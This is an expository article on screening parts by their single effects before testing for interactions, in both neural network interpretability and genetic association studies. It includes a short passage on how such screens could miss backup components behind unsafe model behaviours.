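# Screening by single effects before testing interactions in neural networks, and what it misses for AI safety

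## Interactions between parts of a network, and why they are hard to search for

The details of a neural network's computation come from training rather than from a designer, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to find out by experiment how a network produces a given behaviour. They mostly alter one part of the network at a time and record what happens to the output. But two parts can also interact, meaning they have a joint effect that can't be seen by altering either one alone. Interactions are hard to find because a network has far more pairs of parts than parts.

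Geneticists faced the same difficulty earlier. A person's risk of a disease may depend on a combination of genetic variants, and there are far too many combinations to test casually. Geneticists often test the variants one at a time, then look for interactions only among those that showed some effect. Interpretability researchers now often do much the same with neural networks.

### The parts and how researchers alter them

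Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the running total.

Neurons do about half of a layer's work, in a block called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. Attention heads do the other half by moving information between tokens. Each head computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and copies a mixture of information from the relevant tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a model in which heads in layers 2 to 4 detect simple grammatical relations, such as those between nouns and verbs, and heads in later layers combine them into relations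 that span clauses.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions while using only a few of them at once. Each direction is called a feature, and many features stand for something a person can name, such as a city or a programming language. The list can contain a million features or more.

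A part of a network is any unit that researchers can intervene on separately, and they choose how finely to divide the network. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a part can be a whole layer or a single neuron at one position in the text.

The oldest intervention is ablation, which means removing a part, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring how much worse the network does. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a piece of brain tissue and see which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing one of the 20 units in its first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4.

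Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the value the same part had on a different input, which disrupts the network less than deleting the activation. It uses a clean input, on which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted input, usually a close variant, on which it does not. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, from denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Either way, testing each part requires a new run of the network for each pair of inputs.

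### Single effects and interactions

Write D(i) for the drop in the measured behaviour when a researcher alters part i and leaves the rest alone. This is the single effect of i. Write D(i,j) for the drop when the researcher alters i and j together. The interaction is whatever the two single effects fail to account for:

I(i,j) = D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j)

Computing the interaction between i and j takes four measurements: the intact network, the network without i, the network without j, and the network without both. The interaction also equals [D(i,j) − D(j)] − D(i), the amount by which the effect of removing i changes once j has been removed.

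Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, measured a striking case in DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. The parts were two rows of weights in the same layer, each of which sets one of the numbers that the layer passes on. The measure was the model's loss, its average prediction error, so a rise in loss counts as a drop in performance. Taking the intact model's loss as the zero point, the four measurements were 0 with nothing removed, 0.0218 without the first row, 0.0064 without the second and 2.0400 without both. Hence

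I = 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118

Interaction accounts for nearly 99% of the joint damage from deleting the two rows. That figure depends on how much the experimenters change the rows. When they halved the rows instead of deleting them, the interaction fell to 0.0528.

The sign carries meaning. Under ablation, a positive interaction means that either part can do the job (an OR, with each part a backup for the other), and a negative one means that the job needs both (an AND). Idealised cases, with an output of 1 when the behaviour is fully present and 0 when it is gone, make this easy to check:

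| Arrangement | Nothing removed | i removed | j removed | Both removed | I(i,j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part suffices (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both parts needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both positive and negative interactions occur in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test bed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. They measured how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one. Knocking out one head in layer 10 lowered that preference by only 0.05. When they first knocked out a group of heads that copy the right name to the output, knocking out the same layer 10 head lowered the preference by a further 0.31, so the interaction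 between the head and the group was +0.26. Interactions were negative between the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name and the earlier heads that supply them with information about the repetition. They ranged from −0.004 to −0.503 across all 36 such pairs.

Real measurements do not always fit the idealised table. In a layer of another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, Tzanakakis and colleagues found a row whose removal raised the loss by 287.2% and a second whose removal raised it by 2.2%. Removing both raised it by only 2.1%, so removing the second row undid almost all of the harm from removing the first. The interaction is large and negative, but it is not an AND, because removing both parts of an AND would do at least as much damage as the worse of the single removals. The result looked like a possible programming error, so they measured it again with separately written code and got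 the same values. They do not propose a mechanism for it.

The original papers also use terms inconsistently, especially "redundancy". Meyes and colleagues use it for positive interactions because, if removing two units together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, each must have been compensating for the other. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, applies the same formula but uses the word for negative interactions, on the reasoning that two parts whose damage overlaps are doing overlapping work. Its one clear case has an interaction of −1.806. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) also uses the word for negative interactions. In its experiments, which removed features three at a time from a model of cell biology, 94.1% of the effects were below the sum of the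 single effects and 0.14% were above it.

The first usage is easier to defend, because if two parts really duplicated each other's work, losing one would do little harm. Removing both parts can do less damage than the sum of removing each alone because they are successive steps in one computation, or because the output is already as low as it can go. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), on a particle-physics classifier, labels a stranger case as its most redundant pair: two heads whose single drops add up to 2.244 and whose joint drop is 0.732. At least one of the single drops must have been 1.12 or more, so removing both heads did less harm than removing that one.

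Changing the starting point also reverses the sign of the interaction. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measure what parts contribute when switched on, rather than what is lost when they are removed. The same four runs then give an AND a positive value, which the paper calls synergy.

### The same quantities in genetics

A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people differ, most often by a single letter of DNA. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, records hundreds of thousands of variants and a trait, such as a disease, in thousands of people. It then tests whether people who carry a given variant have the trait more often than people who do not. That association is the variant's single effect, which geneticists call its marginal effect.

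Their word for interaction is epistasis. Where biologists can build the mutants they want, they compute it from four measured values much as interpretability researchers do. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) gives it as the fitness of the double mutant, minus that of each single mutant, plus that of the original. (The sign is again the reverse of I, because the formula counts fitness and not its loss.) In human studies the quantity has to come out of a regression. Kooperberg and LeBlanc (2008), in *Increasing the Power of Identifying Gene-Gene Interactions in Genome-wide Association Studies*, fit the model

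log-odds of disease = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 for people who carry the variant in question and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient b₃ is the interaction. Substituting the four combinations of 0 and 1 shows that it equals the log-odds for people with both variants, minus those for people with only the first, minus those for people with only the second, plus those for people with neither.

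The parallel between a GWAS and a neural network is imperfect. A marginal effect in a GWAS is an average over people, only some of whom carry the other variant. The single effect of a part of a network is usually measured against one background, the network with everything else working. A working backup can therefore hide a part's role completely, whereas a population will normally include some people in whom the backup is missing.

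The genetic precedent also does not settle how common interactions are. *Poor statistical power in population-based association study of gene interaction* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had still found little evidence of epistasis in complex human traits. This may reflect weak tests as much as the biology, as the title suggests.

### Counting the pairs

A set of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 500,000 variants of a typical GWAS form 1.25 × 10¹¹ pairs. The table gives the counts for networks and the time an exhaustive search would take on one machine, assuming it could run the network a thousand times a second. That speed is reasonable for a model as small as GPT-2 small on short prompts and generous for anything larger.

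| Parts | Number | Pairs | Time, one prompt | Time, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| MLP neurons, GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 6.8 × 10⁸ | 8 days | 22 years |
| Features, list of one million | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 16 years | 16,000 years |

Small combinations of heads don't need screening, because it is practical to test all of them. Testing all 487,344 triples of heads in GPT-2 small would take only about eight minutes per prompt. Exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical when larger combinations are included. Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 possible combinations within a set of ten heads, but doing the same for 144 heads would involve more than 10⁴³ combinations.

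An exhaustive search over pairs of features is impractical. Sparsity reduces the work somewhat, because ablating a feature that is inactive on a given prompt changes nothing. But if 100 features in one layer are active at each of 100 positions, a single prompt has 10,000 candidates and 5 × 10⁷ pairs, which would take 14 hours to test at the speed of a very small model. A thousand varied prompts would take more than a year and a half. In large models, even testing single effects takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 × 10⁹ neurons-at-a-position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each once would take 2.7 billion runs, and they form about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

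Geneticists have searched comparable numbers of pairs exhaustively. Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, tested all pairs among about 300,000 variants, some 4.5 × 10¹⁰, for ten diseases. This is feasible because a GWAS collects its data once. Every pair of variants already occurs in the participants in various combinations, so testing a pair is a short calculation on stored records. In a network, the effect of removing parts i and j together is unknown until someone runs the network without them. Geneticists face a different problem, which is that with so many tests, some results will look impressive by chance. Murk and DeWan therefore required a p-value below 10⁻¹². The computation can also be slow. *GWIS*, which presents a faster program for such searches, reports that existing methods take weeks or months when a study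 has 5 million variants.

The search is usually done in two stages. A screen measures every part's single effect and keeps only the parts that pass a threshold, and a pair test then measures interactions among those parts. *Genome-Wide Search for Gene-Gene Interactions in Colorectal Cancer* describes a genome-wide association study that started from 2.1 million variants and kept the 606 with the strongest associations, which left 183,315 pairs to consider instead of 2.2 × 10¹². *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association* (Evans, Marchini and colleagues, 2006) also considered a looser rule that tests a pair if either variant passes the screen. Geneticists have disagreed about how such filters affect the chance of finding a real interaction. In neural networks, the screen typically ranks parts by patching or by a quick gradient estimate of it. Keeping the top thousand of a million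 features leaves 499,500 pairs, about a millionth of the original number. Both versions of the procedure assume what statisticians call heredity, which means that strong interactions occur among parts that also have single effects. Strong heredity requires both parts to have single effects, while weak heredity requires at least one to have them.

The two rows in DNABERT-2 strongly violate that assumption. Their single effects are 0.0218 and 0.0064, so a screen that required a loss increase of even 0.03 would discard both and miss their joint effect of 2.04. It is less clear whether such pairs matter for AI safety. Safety researchers use the same kind of search to find the parts behind behaviours such as deception or the refusal of dangerous requests. If the screen discarded a backup, an unwanted behaviour could continue after they had removed every part they found. However, *Gotta Catch them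 all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), describes three heads as backups for one another, and two of them were the most influential in their layer when removed singly. A screen would probably have kept those two. Researchers still need to find out which interactions a two-stage search misses and whether unsafe behaviour depends on interactions of that kind.

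## How geneticists screen variants before testing pairs

Geneticists have disagreed since about 2005 over whether a two-stage search finds more interactions than an exhaustive one. Screening leaves fewer pairs to test, so weaker evidence is enough to accept a pair. But the search can't find an interaction if the screen discarded the variants involved.

### The procedure

Kooperberg and LeBlanc set out the usual version, for a study that compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls):

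1. Choose a threshold for the screen, such as p < 0.01. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong by chance if the variant has no effect.
2. Fit a separate regression for each variant, with that variant as the only predictor of disease, and keep the variants whose p-values fall below the threshold.
3. Form every pair of the variants kept.
4. For each pair, fit a regression on both variants and their product, and test whether the coefficient of the product, b₃, differs from zero.
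5. Correct for the number of pairs tested. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false positive, usually 0.05, by the number of tests.

An exhaustive search of 500,000 variants tests 1.25 × 10¹¹ pairs, so a pair needs p < 4 × 10⁻¹³ to count as significant. Screening the variants individually at p < 0.01 would let through about 5,000 by chance. If 5,000 survive, they form 12.5 million pairs, and the threshold for a pair rises to 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times higher.

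Under the looser rule, only one variant in a pair has to pass, so researchers must test each of the 5,000 survivors against all the other variants, or about 2.5 billion pairs. The last column of the table shows how far from zero an estimate of b₃ must reach, in standard errors (the typical size of the estimate's random error).

| Search | Pairs tested | p-value required | Standard errors from zero |
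|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.25 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.3 |
| At least one variant passes the screen | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.7 |
| Both variants pass the screen | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.9 |

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so going from 7.3 to 5.9 helps about as much as recruiting 50% more people.

In practice, the screen tends to be loose when both variants must pass and strict when only one must. Barhdadi and Dubé (2007), in *Two-stage strategies to detect gene × gene interactions in case-control data*, used p < 0.05 or p < 0.1 when both had to pass. When only one had to pass, they required it to be significant after correction for the number of variants tested, so that few variants would need testing against all the others. *Properties of Local Interactions and Their Potential Value in Complementing Genome-Wide Association* applied a similar rule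 to 514,662 variants. A pair had to reach p < 3.8 × 10⁻¹³, unless one of its variants had a single effect at p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, in which case p < 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ was enough. Four of the six pairs it reported qualified under the easier threshold. That threshold is a little too generous, because it is 0.05 divided by the number of possible partners for just one variant, and several variants had strong single effects.

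A screen can also set priorities without discarding any candidates. *Two-stage penalized regression screening to detect biomarker-treatment interactions in randomized clinical trials* describes a scheme that tests every candidate but divides the 0.05 significance level unequally. The top-ranked group from the first stage shares half of it, the next group, twice as large, shares a quarter, and so on. If the top group has five members, each needs p < 0.005, and each of the next ten needs p < 0.00125. This saves no computing, but the test can still detect a strong interaction that ranked low in the first stage.

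### Why it is enough to correct for the pairs tested

Step 5 can correct for only 12.5 million pairs, even though the search started with 1.25 × 10¹¹, as long as passing the screen is independent of the interaction test's p-value for pairs with no real interaction. The pairs that pass are then no more likely than any others to produce a false positive, and the expected number of false positives among them is 12.5 million × 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.05.

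A screen based on the interaction test itself would break this condition. Suppose a researcher computed the interaction p-value of every pair, kept the pairs below 0.01 and corrected only for those. About 1.25 × 10⁹ pairs would pass by chance, so the corrected threshold would be 4 × 10⁻¹¹. But any of the original 1.25 × 10¹¹ pairs could fall below that threshold by chance, so the expected number of false positives would be about five, 100 times what the researcher intended.

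Screening by single effects avoids the problem because luck affects the two estimates in different ways. Take a trait measured on a scale, such as height, and divide people into four equal groups: carriers of both variants, of only the first, of only the second, and of neither. Call the average trait in these groups m₁₁, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₀₀. Then

single effect of the first variant = (m₁₁ + m₁₀)/2 − (m₀₁ + m₀₀)/2

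interaction = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

If the people in the first group happen to be tall, both estimates go up. If those in the second group happen to be tall, the estimate of the single effect goes up by the same amount, but the estimate of the interaction goes down. The effects of the other two groups cancel in the same way, so the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. Kooperberg and LeBlanc prove this for linear regression with groups of any size.

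Most disease studies use logistic regression on cases and controls, where Kooperberg and LeBlanc did not expect exact independence. They relied on simulations, in which the false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%. Dai, Kooperberg and colleagues (2012) later proved in *Two-stage testing procedures with independent filtering for genome-wide gene-environment interaction* that the estimates are independent in logistic regression too when the sample is large, and that correcting only for the tests performed then keeps the error rate at its intended level. They wrote about interactions between a variant and an environmental exposure such as a drug, but Millstein (2013) pointed out in *Screening-testing approaches for gene-gene and gene-environment interactions using independent statistics* that the theory applies equally to pairs of variants.

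The search is valid if the random errors in the two stages are independent, but to be useful it also needs the true effects to be related. *Identifying significant gene-environment interactions using a combination of screening testing and hierarchical* explains that screening raises the chance of success when real interactions tend to come with a strong first-stage result. This is the heredity assumption, and the proofs don't cover it; they cover only the independence of the errors.

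*Genome-wide Interaction Study Implicates VGLL2 and Alcohol Exposure and PRL and Smoking*, a study of cleft lip and palate, shows the problem with a screen that is not independent of the test that follows it. The screen tested each variant's single effect and its interaction with an exposure jointly, so a variant could pass because its interaction looked strong by chance. In simulations, variants that passed then had to reach p < 0.00275 to keep the actual false positive rate at 5%. That threshold is about 18 times stricter than the usual 0.05, before any correction for the number of tests.

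Whether a screen is safe depends on the test that follows it. Slides from Fred Hutch, the research centre in Seattle where Kooperberg works, give the example of a screen that looks for a correlation between a variant and an exposure in cases and controls together. This screen is independent of the standard interaction test but not of a "case-only" test, which infers an interaction from the same correlation among the cases.

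Researchers have several remedies when the two stages are dependent. The cleft study used simulation to find a stricter threshold, while *An approach to identify gene-environment interactions and reveal new biological insight* recommends repeating the second test on new data. Another common remedy is to shuffle the disease labels and see how large the statistics get by chance, but this works badly for interactions because it also destroys the single effects. Kooperberg and LeBlanc preserved the single effects by multiplying each person's contribution to the interaction statistics by a random number. They repeated this 1,000 times and recorded the largest statistic each time. For their single-effect screen, this gave almost the same results as the Bonferroni correction.

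### Whether screening finds more interactions

A search's power is the chance that it finds an interaction that exists. Three simulation studies compared the power of two-stage and exhaustive searches, and their conclusions differed.

In *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases* (2005), Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon compared three ways to search for disease variants: testing variants singly, testing all pairs, and testing pairs of variants that had passed a loose screen at p < 0.10. They simulated two disease variants among 300,000 markers, in samples of 1,000 to 4,000 cases and as many controls. In their first disease model, each variant multiplies the odds of disease independently of the other. In the second, the odds rise only in people who carry both variants, and extra copies of either raise them further. The third is the same except that extra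 copies make no difference.

The exhaustive and two-stage pair searches both often beat single-variant testing at finding the two variants, despite the much heavier correction for multiple testing. The two-stage search did not do much better than the exhaustive one. The exhaustive search was also practical to run, taking about 33 hours on a ten-node cluster for 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls.

Evans and colleagues covered far more kinds of interaction. People carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, so a pair of variants gives nine combinations. Evans and colleagues examined all 50 distinct ways for a trait to be high or low across these combinations, plus a model with no interaction. They varied how common each variant was but kept the pair's share of the variation in the trait at 5%. With 1,500 people and 100,000 markers, an exhaustive search had roughly an 80% chance of finding such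 a pair.

Screening mostly reduced the power to detect interactions. When both variants had to pass, power fell as the screen got stricter, except for a small gain in a minority of cases. When only one had to pass, power held up better but did not improve overall. Even a screen at p < 0.5 reduced power for some unusual interactions, such as one that requires exactly one copy of one variant and either none or two of the other.

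Kooperberg and LeBlanc found the opposite. In their main simulations, screening on single effects raised power by as much as 40%, even though the variants had no effect in people who carried only one of them. The screen worked because comparing all carriers of one variant with everyone else still picks up a diluted form of an effect that exists only in carriers of both. They then calculated power for a full-sized study with 500,000 variants, 2,000 cases and 2,000 controls. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the interaction multiplies the odds of disease in carriers of both variants.

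| Share of people who carry each variant | Odds ratio | All pairs | Screen at 0.05 | Screen at 0.01 | Screen at 0.001 | Screen at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.01 | 10% | 35% | 56% | 80% | 75% |
| 40% | 2.46 | 60% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 3.32 | 38% | 72% | 80% | 66% | 39% |
| 20% | 4.06 | 76% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 78% |

These figures use a lenient standard that accepts three false positives on average. For the rarer variants, they show that a screening threshold of 0.0001 is too strict and loses almost all the advantage over testing every pair. Kooperberg and LeBlanc recommend a threshold of around 0.005. Screening did worse than testing all pairs only when the interaction partly cancelled the single effects.

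Kooperberg and LeBlanc attribute the disagreement mainly to the two studies' different choices of interactions. They concentrated on interactions in which carrying more of either variant pushes the risk in a consistent direction, because they considered these plausible. Evans and colleagues gave equal attention to patterns they themselves called exotic, which single-variant tests are poor at detecting.

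This can't be the whole explanation, because in both the main example in Evans and colleagues and the interaction that Kooperberg and LeBlanc simulated, the trait changes only in people who carry both variants. Even in that example, Evans and colleagues found a gain only when the two variants were about equally common. Kooperberg and LeBlanc made them equally common except in simulations based on real genotypes, where one was about twice as common as the other and screening still raised power. If one variant is much more common than the other, few people lack it, so its single effect is hard to detect and the screen tends to discard it.

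The type of pair test matters too. The third disease model in Marchini and colleagues again uses the same interaction, with equally common variants, and screening still brought little benefit. Both earlier studies describe correcting for the expected number of pairs left after screening, not for all possible pairs, as Kooperberg and LeBlanc suggest they may have done. They lost power because of their pair test. It measured whether two variants together had any association with the trait, including single effects, so variants that had passed the screen were bound to do well on it. To compensate, both teams subtracted from each pair's score the minimum its two variants needed to pass the screen.

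The subtraction cancels nearly all the benefit of testing fewer pairs. With 300,000 markers, a pair must score about 73.2 to pass an exhaustive search. Screening at p < 0.10 leaves a hundredth as many pairs, which would lower the required score to 63.2, but the 9.2-point subtraction raises it to 72.4. This two-stage search therefore has almost nothing to gain and can still lose pairs at the screen. Marchini and colleagues acknowledged that their correction was conservative and expected a better one to increase power. Kooperberg and LeBlanc didn't need the subtraction because they tested only the interaction, which is independent of the screen.

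The results are therefore compatible. Screening helps when the interaction gives each variant a detectable effect on its own and the pair test is independent of the screen. Geneticists do not know how often real interactions meet the first requirement, and they cannot find out from simulations.

Wang, Sul and colleagues (2015), in *Gene-Gene Interactions Detection Using a Two-stage Model*, designed a method called TEPAA to save time without losing power. It uses the mathematical relationship between a pair's association statistic and the statistics of its individual variants to calculate the probability that a pair strong enough to pass the pair test will also pass a given screen. Researchers can then choose a screen that loses very few such pairs. On data from a Finnish birth cohort, TEPAA ran 63 times faster than an exhaustive search and kept 99% of the exhaustive search's power. If pair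 tests take up most of the running time, a 63-fold speedup means that the screen kept about one variant in eight, far more than the roughly one in 3,500 kept in the colorectal cancer study.

### Current practice

Two-stage searches remain common. *A note on p-value multiple-testing adjustment* (Lewinger, Kawaguchi and Gauderman, 2023) describes them as the best available way to find interactions between variants and environmental exposures. Several recent searches for interacting pairs of variants use the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data from about 500,000 people.

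In *Complex genetic effects linked to plasma protein abundance in the UK Biobank*, Sigurdsson, Gräf and colleagues (2025) combined a single-effect screen with a neural network. For each of 2,922 blood proteins, they tested 424,097 variants one at a time for association with the protein's level and kept those with p < 0.001, usually fewer than 1,000. They chose this threshold to keep the network from fitting noise without losing too many real signals. They then trained a network to predict the protein's level from the remaining variants and from facts such as age and sex, and compared it with a linear model, which adds up separate effects.

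The network predicted 171 proteins significantly better than the linear model, and 138 of these differences remained after a change in the measurement scale. Age, sex and other non-genetic factors explained 123 of these 138. For the remaining 15 proteins, the team took the 128 variants that most influenced the network's predictions and tested pairs on different chromosomes. Eight proteins had at least one significant interaction. Of the 784 interactions found, 96% linked the same two chromosomes, mostly near the blood-group gene *ABO* and the gene *FUT2*. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the 784 probably reflect a small number of distinct interactions.

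The proofs of independence do not cover that last filter. The team trained the network on the same 34,947 people it then used to test the pairs, so the network could have favoured variants whose interactions looked strong by chance. Replication provides better evidence. The known interaction between *ABO* and *FUT2* and a new one between *ABO* and *FUT3* both appeared again in a separate group of 1,757 Finns.

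Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EpiSNPdb*, used much looser thresholds to build a database of interactions in 16 types of cancer. An average of 10,824 variants per cancer passed a screen at p < 0.05, which gave about 59 million pairs to test. A Bonferroni correction would require p < 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but they accepted any pair with p < 10⁻⁵ on at least one of three tests and collected 202,032. They describe these as exploratory candidates, and many are probably false. They then removed pairs with very rare combinations of variants and reanalysed the rest with a method suited to studies with few cases and many controls, which left only 71,649. The reanalysis used the same people and required only p < 0.05, so a real interaction strong enough to reach 10⁻⁵ should have passed easily.

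Some studies that use newer tests also filter variants by their single effects. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction* (2025) tested whether a variant interacts with the rest of the genome as a whole, but ran this test only on 15,601 variants that already had single effects. *Cis-epistasis at the LPA locus and risk of cardiovascular diseases* (2021) skipped this filter. It used graphics processors to run a quick interaction test on every pair, then passed pairs with p < 10⁻⁸ to a slower second stage.

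In *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept two stages but changed the first to test whether each variant's effect depends on a person's polygenic score, a prediction of the trait that adds up the effects of many variants. They then tested each variant that passed against all the others and found 38 interacting pairs across 21 traits. In an earlier study, *Complex effects of sequence variants on lipid levels and coronary artery disease*, Snaebjarnarson, Helgadottir and colleagues had also looked for interactions with polygenic scores, but only among variants that on their own changed the average or the spread of a trait. Ferreira and colleagues found an interaction affecting apolipoprotein A, a protein that carries fats in the blood, at a variant near the immune gene *HLA-DQB1*. The earlier study never tested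 that variant for interactions because the variant alone had shown no effect on the average or the spread of a trait.

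## When an interaction leaves little or no single effect

A variable can appear to have no effect on its own, as the variant near *HLA-DQB1* did, and still have a large effect in combination with another. Its single effect is an average over its partner's possible states, and that average can be small or exactly zero even when the effects being averaged are large.

### The single effect as an average

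Take two independent variables that are each either on or off, such as two genetic variants that a person may or may not carry. They are on with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Let e₁ be the change in the outcome from switching the first variable on while the second is on, and e₀ the same change while the second is off. Then

single effect of the first variable = p₂e₁ + (1 − p₂)e₀

interaction = e₁ − e₀

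(As in the genetic formulas, the interaction has the opposite sign to I.) The interaction depends only on the rule that turns the two variables into an outcome, while the single effect also depends on how often the second variable is on. The table gives both for AND, OR and XOR ("exclusive or"), where the outcome occurs only when exactly one of the two variables is on.

| Rule | e₁ | e₀ | Single effect of the first variable | Second on 1% of the time | Second on half the time | Second always on |
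|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | p₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 − p₂ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2p₂ | 0.98 | 0 | −1 |

The last column corresponds to the usual ablation experiment, where AND and XOR are fully visible and OR is invisible.

In XOR, the first variable's single effect is zero when p₂ is one half, because switching that variable on then causes the outcome as often as it prevents it. If the second variable is on 45% of the time instead, the effect is 0.1, which a large study would detect. The second variable's single effect is 1 − 2p₁, which is zero only when p₁ is one half. A screen that requires both variables to pass therefore misses an XOR pair if either frequency is one half, while a screen that requires only one to pass misses it only if both are. Testing every pair doesn't help when there are three variables, each on half the time, and the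 outcome occurs when an odd number of them are on, because all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) uses the term "interaction-only signal" for pairs of variables that give a lot of information about the outcome together but almost none separately. XOR is the extreme case when each input is 1 with probability one half, because the two inputs together determine the outcome completely while either one alone gives no information about it.

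AND never disappears completely, but a rare partner hides it. When both variables have the same frequency p, simple algebra splits the outcome into four terms:

x₁x₂ = p² + p(x₁ − p) + p(x₂ − p) + (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

The first term is a constant, the next two are the single effects and the last is the interaction. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The single effects contribute 2p³(1 − p) and the interaction contributes p²(1 − p)², which makes the interaction's share of the total

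(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The interaction share is one third at p = 0.5, 82% at p = 0.1 and 99.8% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.9 it is only 5%, even though the rule is still AND. A small interaction share is therefore no evidence that the variables act separately.

An exhaustive search of observed data would not do much better with the rare case. If each of two variants occurs in one person in a thousand, one person in a million carries both, and a study the size of the UK Biobank would include an average of 0.5 such people. In a network, researchers can create the missing combination by writing a prompt that activates two rare features at once, but they need a reason to try that pair, and single effects measured on ordinary prompts will not give them one.

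### Opposite influences that cancel

A part can also have two opposite effects that cancel. Suppose part i adds 1 to a network's output directly and also activates part j, which subtracts 1. Removing i alone doesn't change the output, because both contributions disappear. Removing j alone raises the output by 1, and removing both leaves it unchanged. In terms of drops, D(i) = 0, D(j) = −1 and D(i,j) = 0, so I(i,j) = 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. A screen discards this pair if it requires both parts to have a single effect, but keeps it if only one part needs one and parts are ranked by the absolute size of their effects.

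Averaging over inputs can also hide a part's single effect. If it raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though its effect on each prompt may be large.

### The same part in different backgrounds

The size of a single effect depends on both the rule and the distribution of backgrounds over which it is measured. In DNABERT-2, deleting the first of the two rows of weights did 93 times as much damage when the second row had already been deleted as when it was intact. An experimenter who averaged over these two backgrounds would record an effect of about 1.03 and keep the row for interaction testing.

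Geneticists see similar changes in yeast. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* reports that the effect of deleting a gene differed between strains for 242 genes. These genes had more known interaction partners than other genes, by about half a standard deviation.

Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, studied an unusual colony shape that yeast develops only with the right variants at five places in the genome. At each place they found a gene whose deletion abolished the trait, so in a strain with all five variants, each of these genes has the largest possible single effect.

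The same five places would look far less important in a simple cross between a strain with all five variants and a strain with none. If offspring had an independent 50% chance of inheriting each variant, only one in 32 would show the trait. Having one particular variant would raise the chance from zero to one in 16, so each single effect would be 0.0625. Single effects would account for 16% of the variation, pairwise interactions for 32%, and interactions among three or more places for the remaining 52%. Taylor and Ehrenreich located the five places by backcrossing (mating offspring with a parent strain again) and sequencing selected offspring.

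### When a screen keeps every relevant variable

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which screening by single effects is safe. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, analysed a screen that ranks variables by their correlation with the outcome and keeps a number smaller than the number of observations, n. Such a screen has the "sure screening" property if the probability that it keeps every relevant variable approaches 1 as n grows. They assumed a linear model,

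y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + noise

in which the relevant variables are those with nonzero coefficients. The condition that matters most here has two parts. For every relevant variable,

|βᵢ| ≥ c₂/n^κ and |cov(y, xᵢ)/βᵢ| ≥ c₃

where c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. Multiplying the two gives |cov(y, xᵢ)| ≥ c₂c₃/n^κ. In other words, every relevant variable must vary with the outcome when considered alone. The relationship may weaken as studies get larger, but κ has to be below one half. The random error in a correlation shrinks as 1/√n, and a signal that shrank faster would be lost in it.

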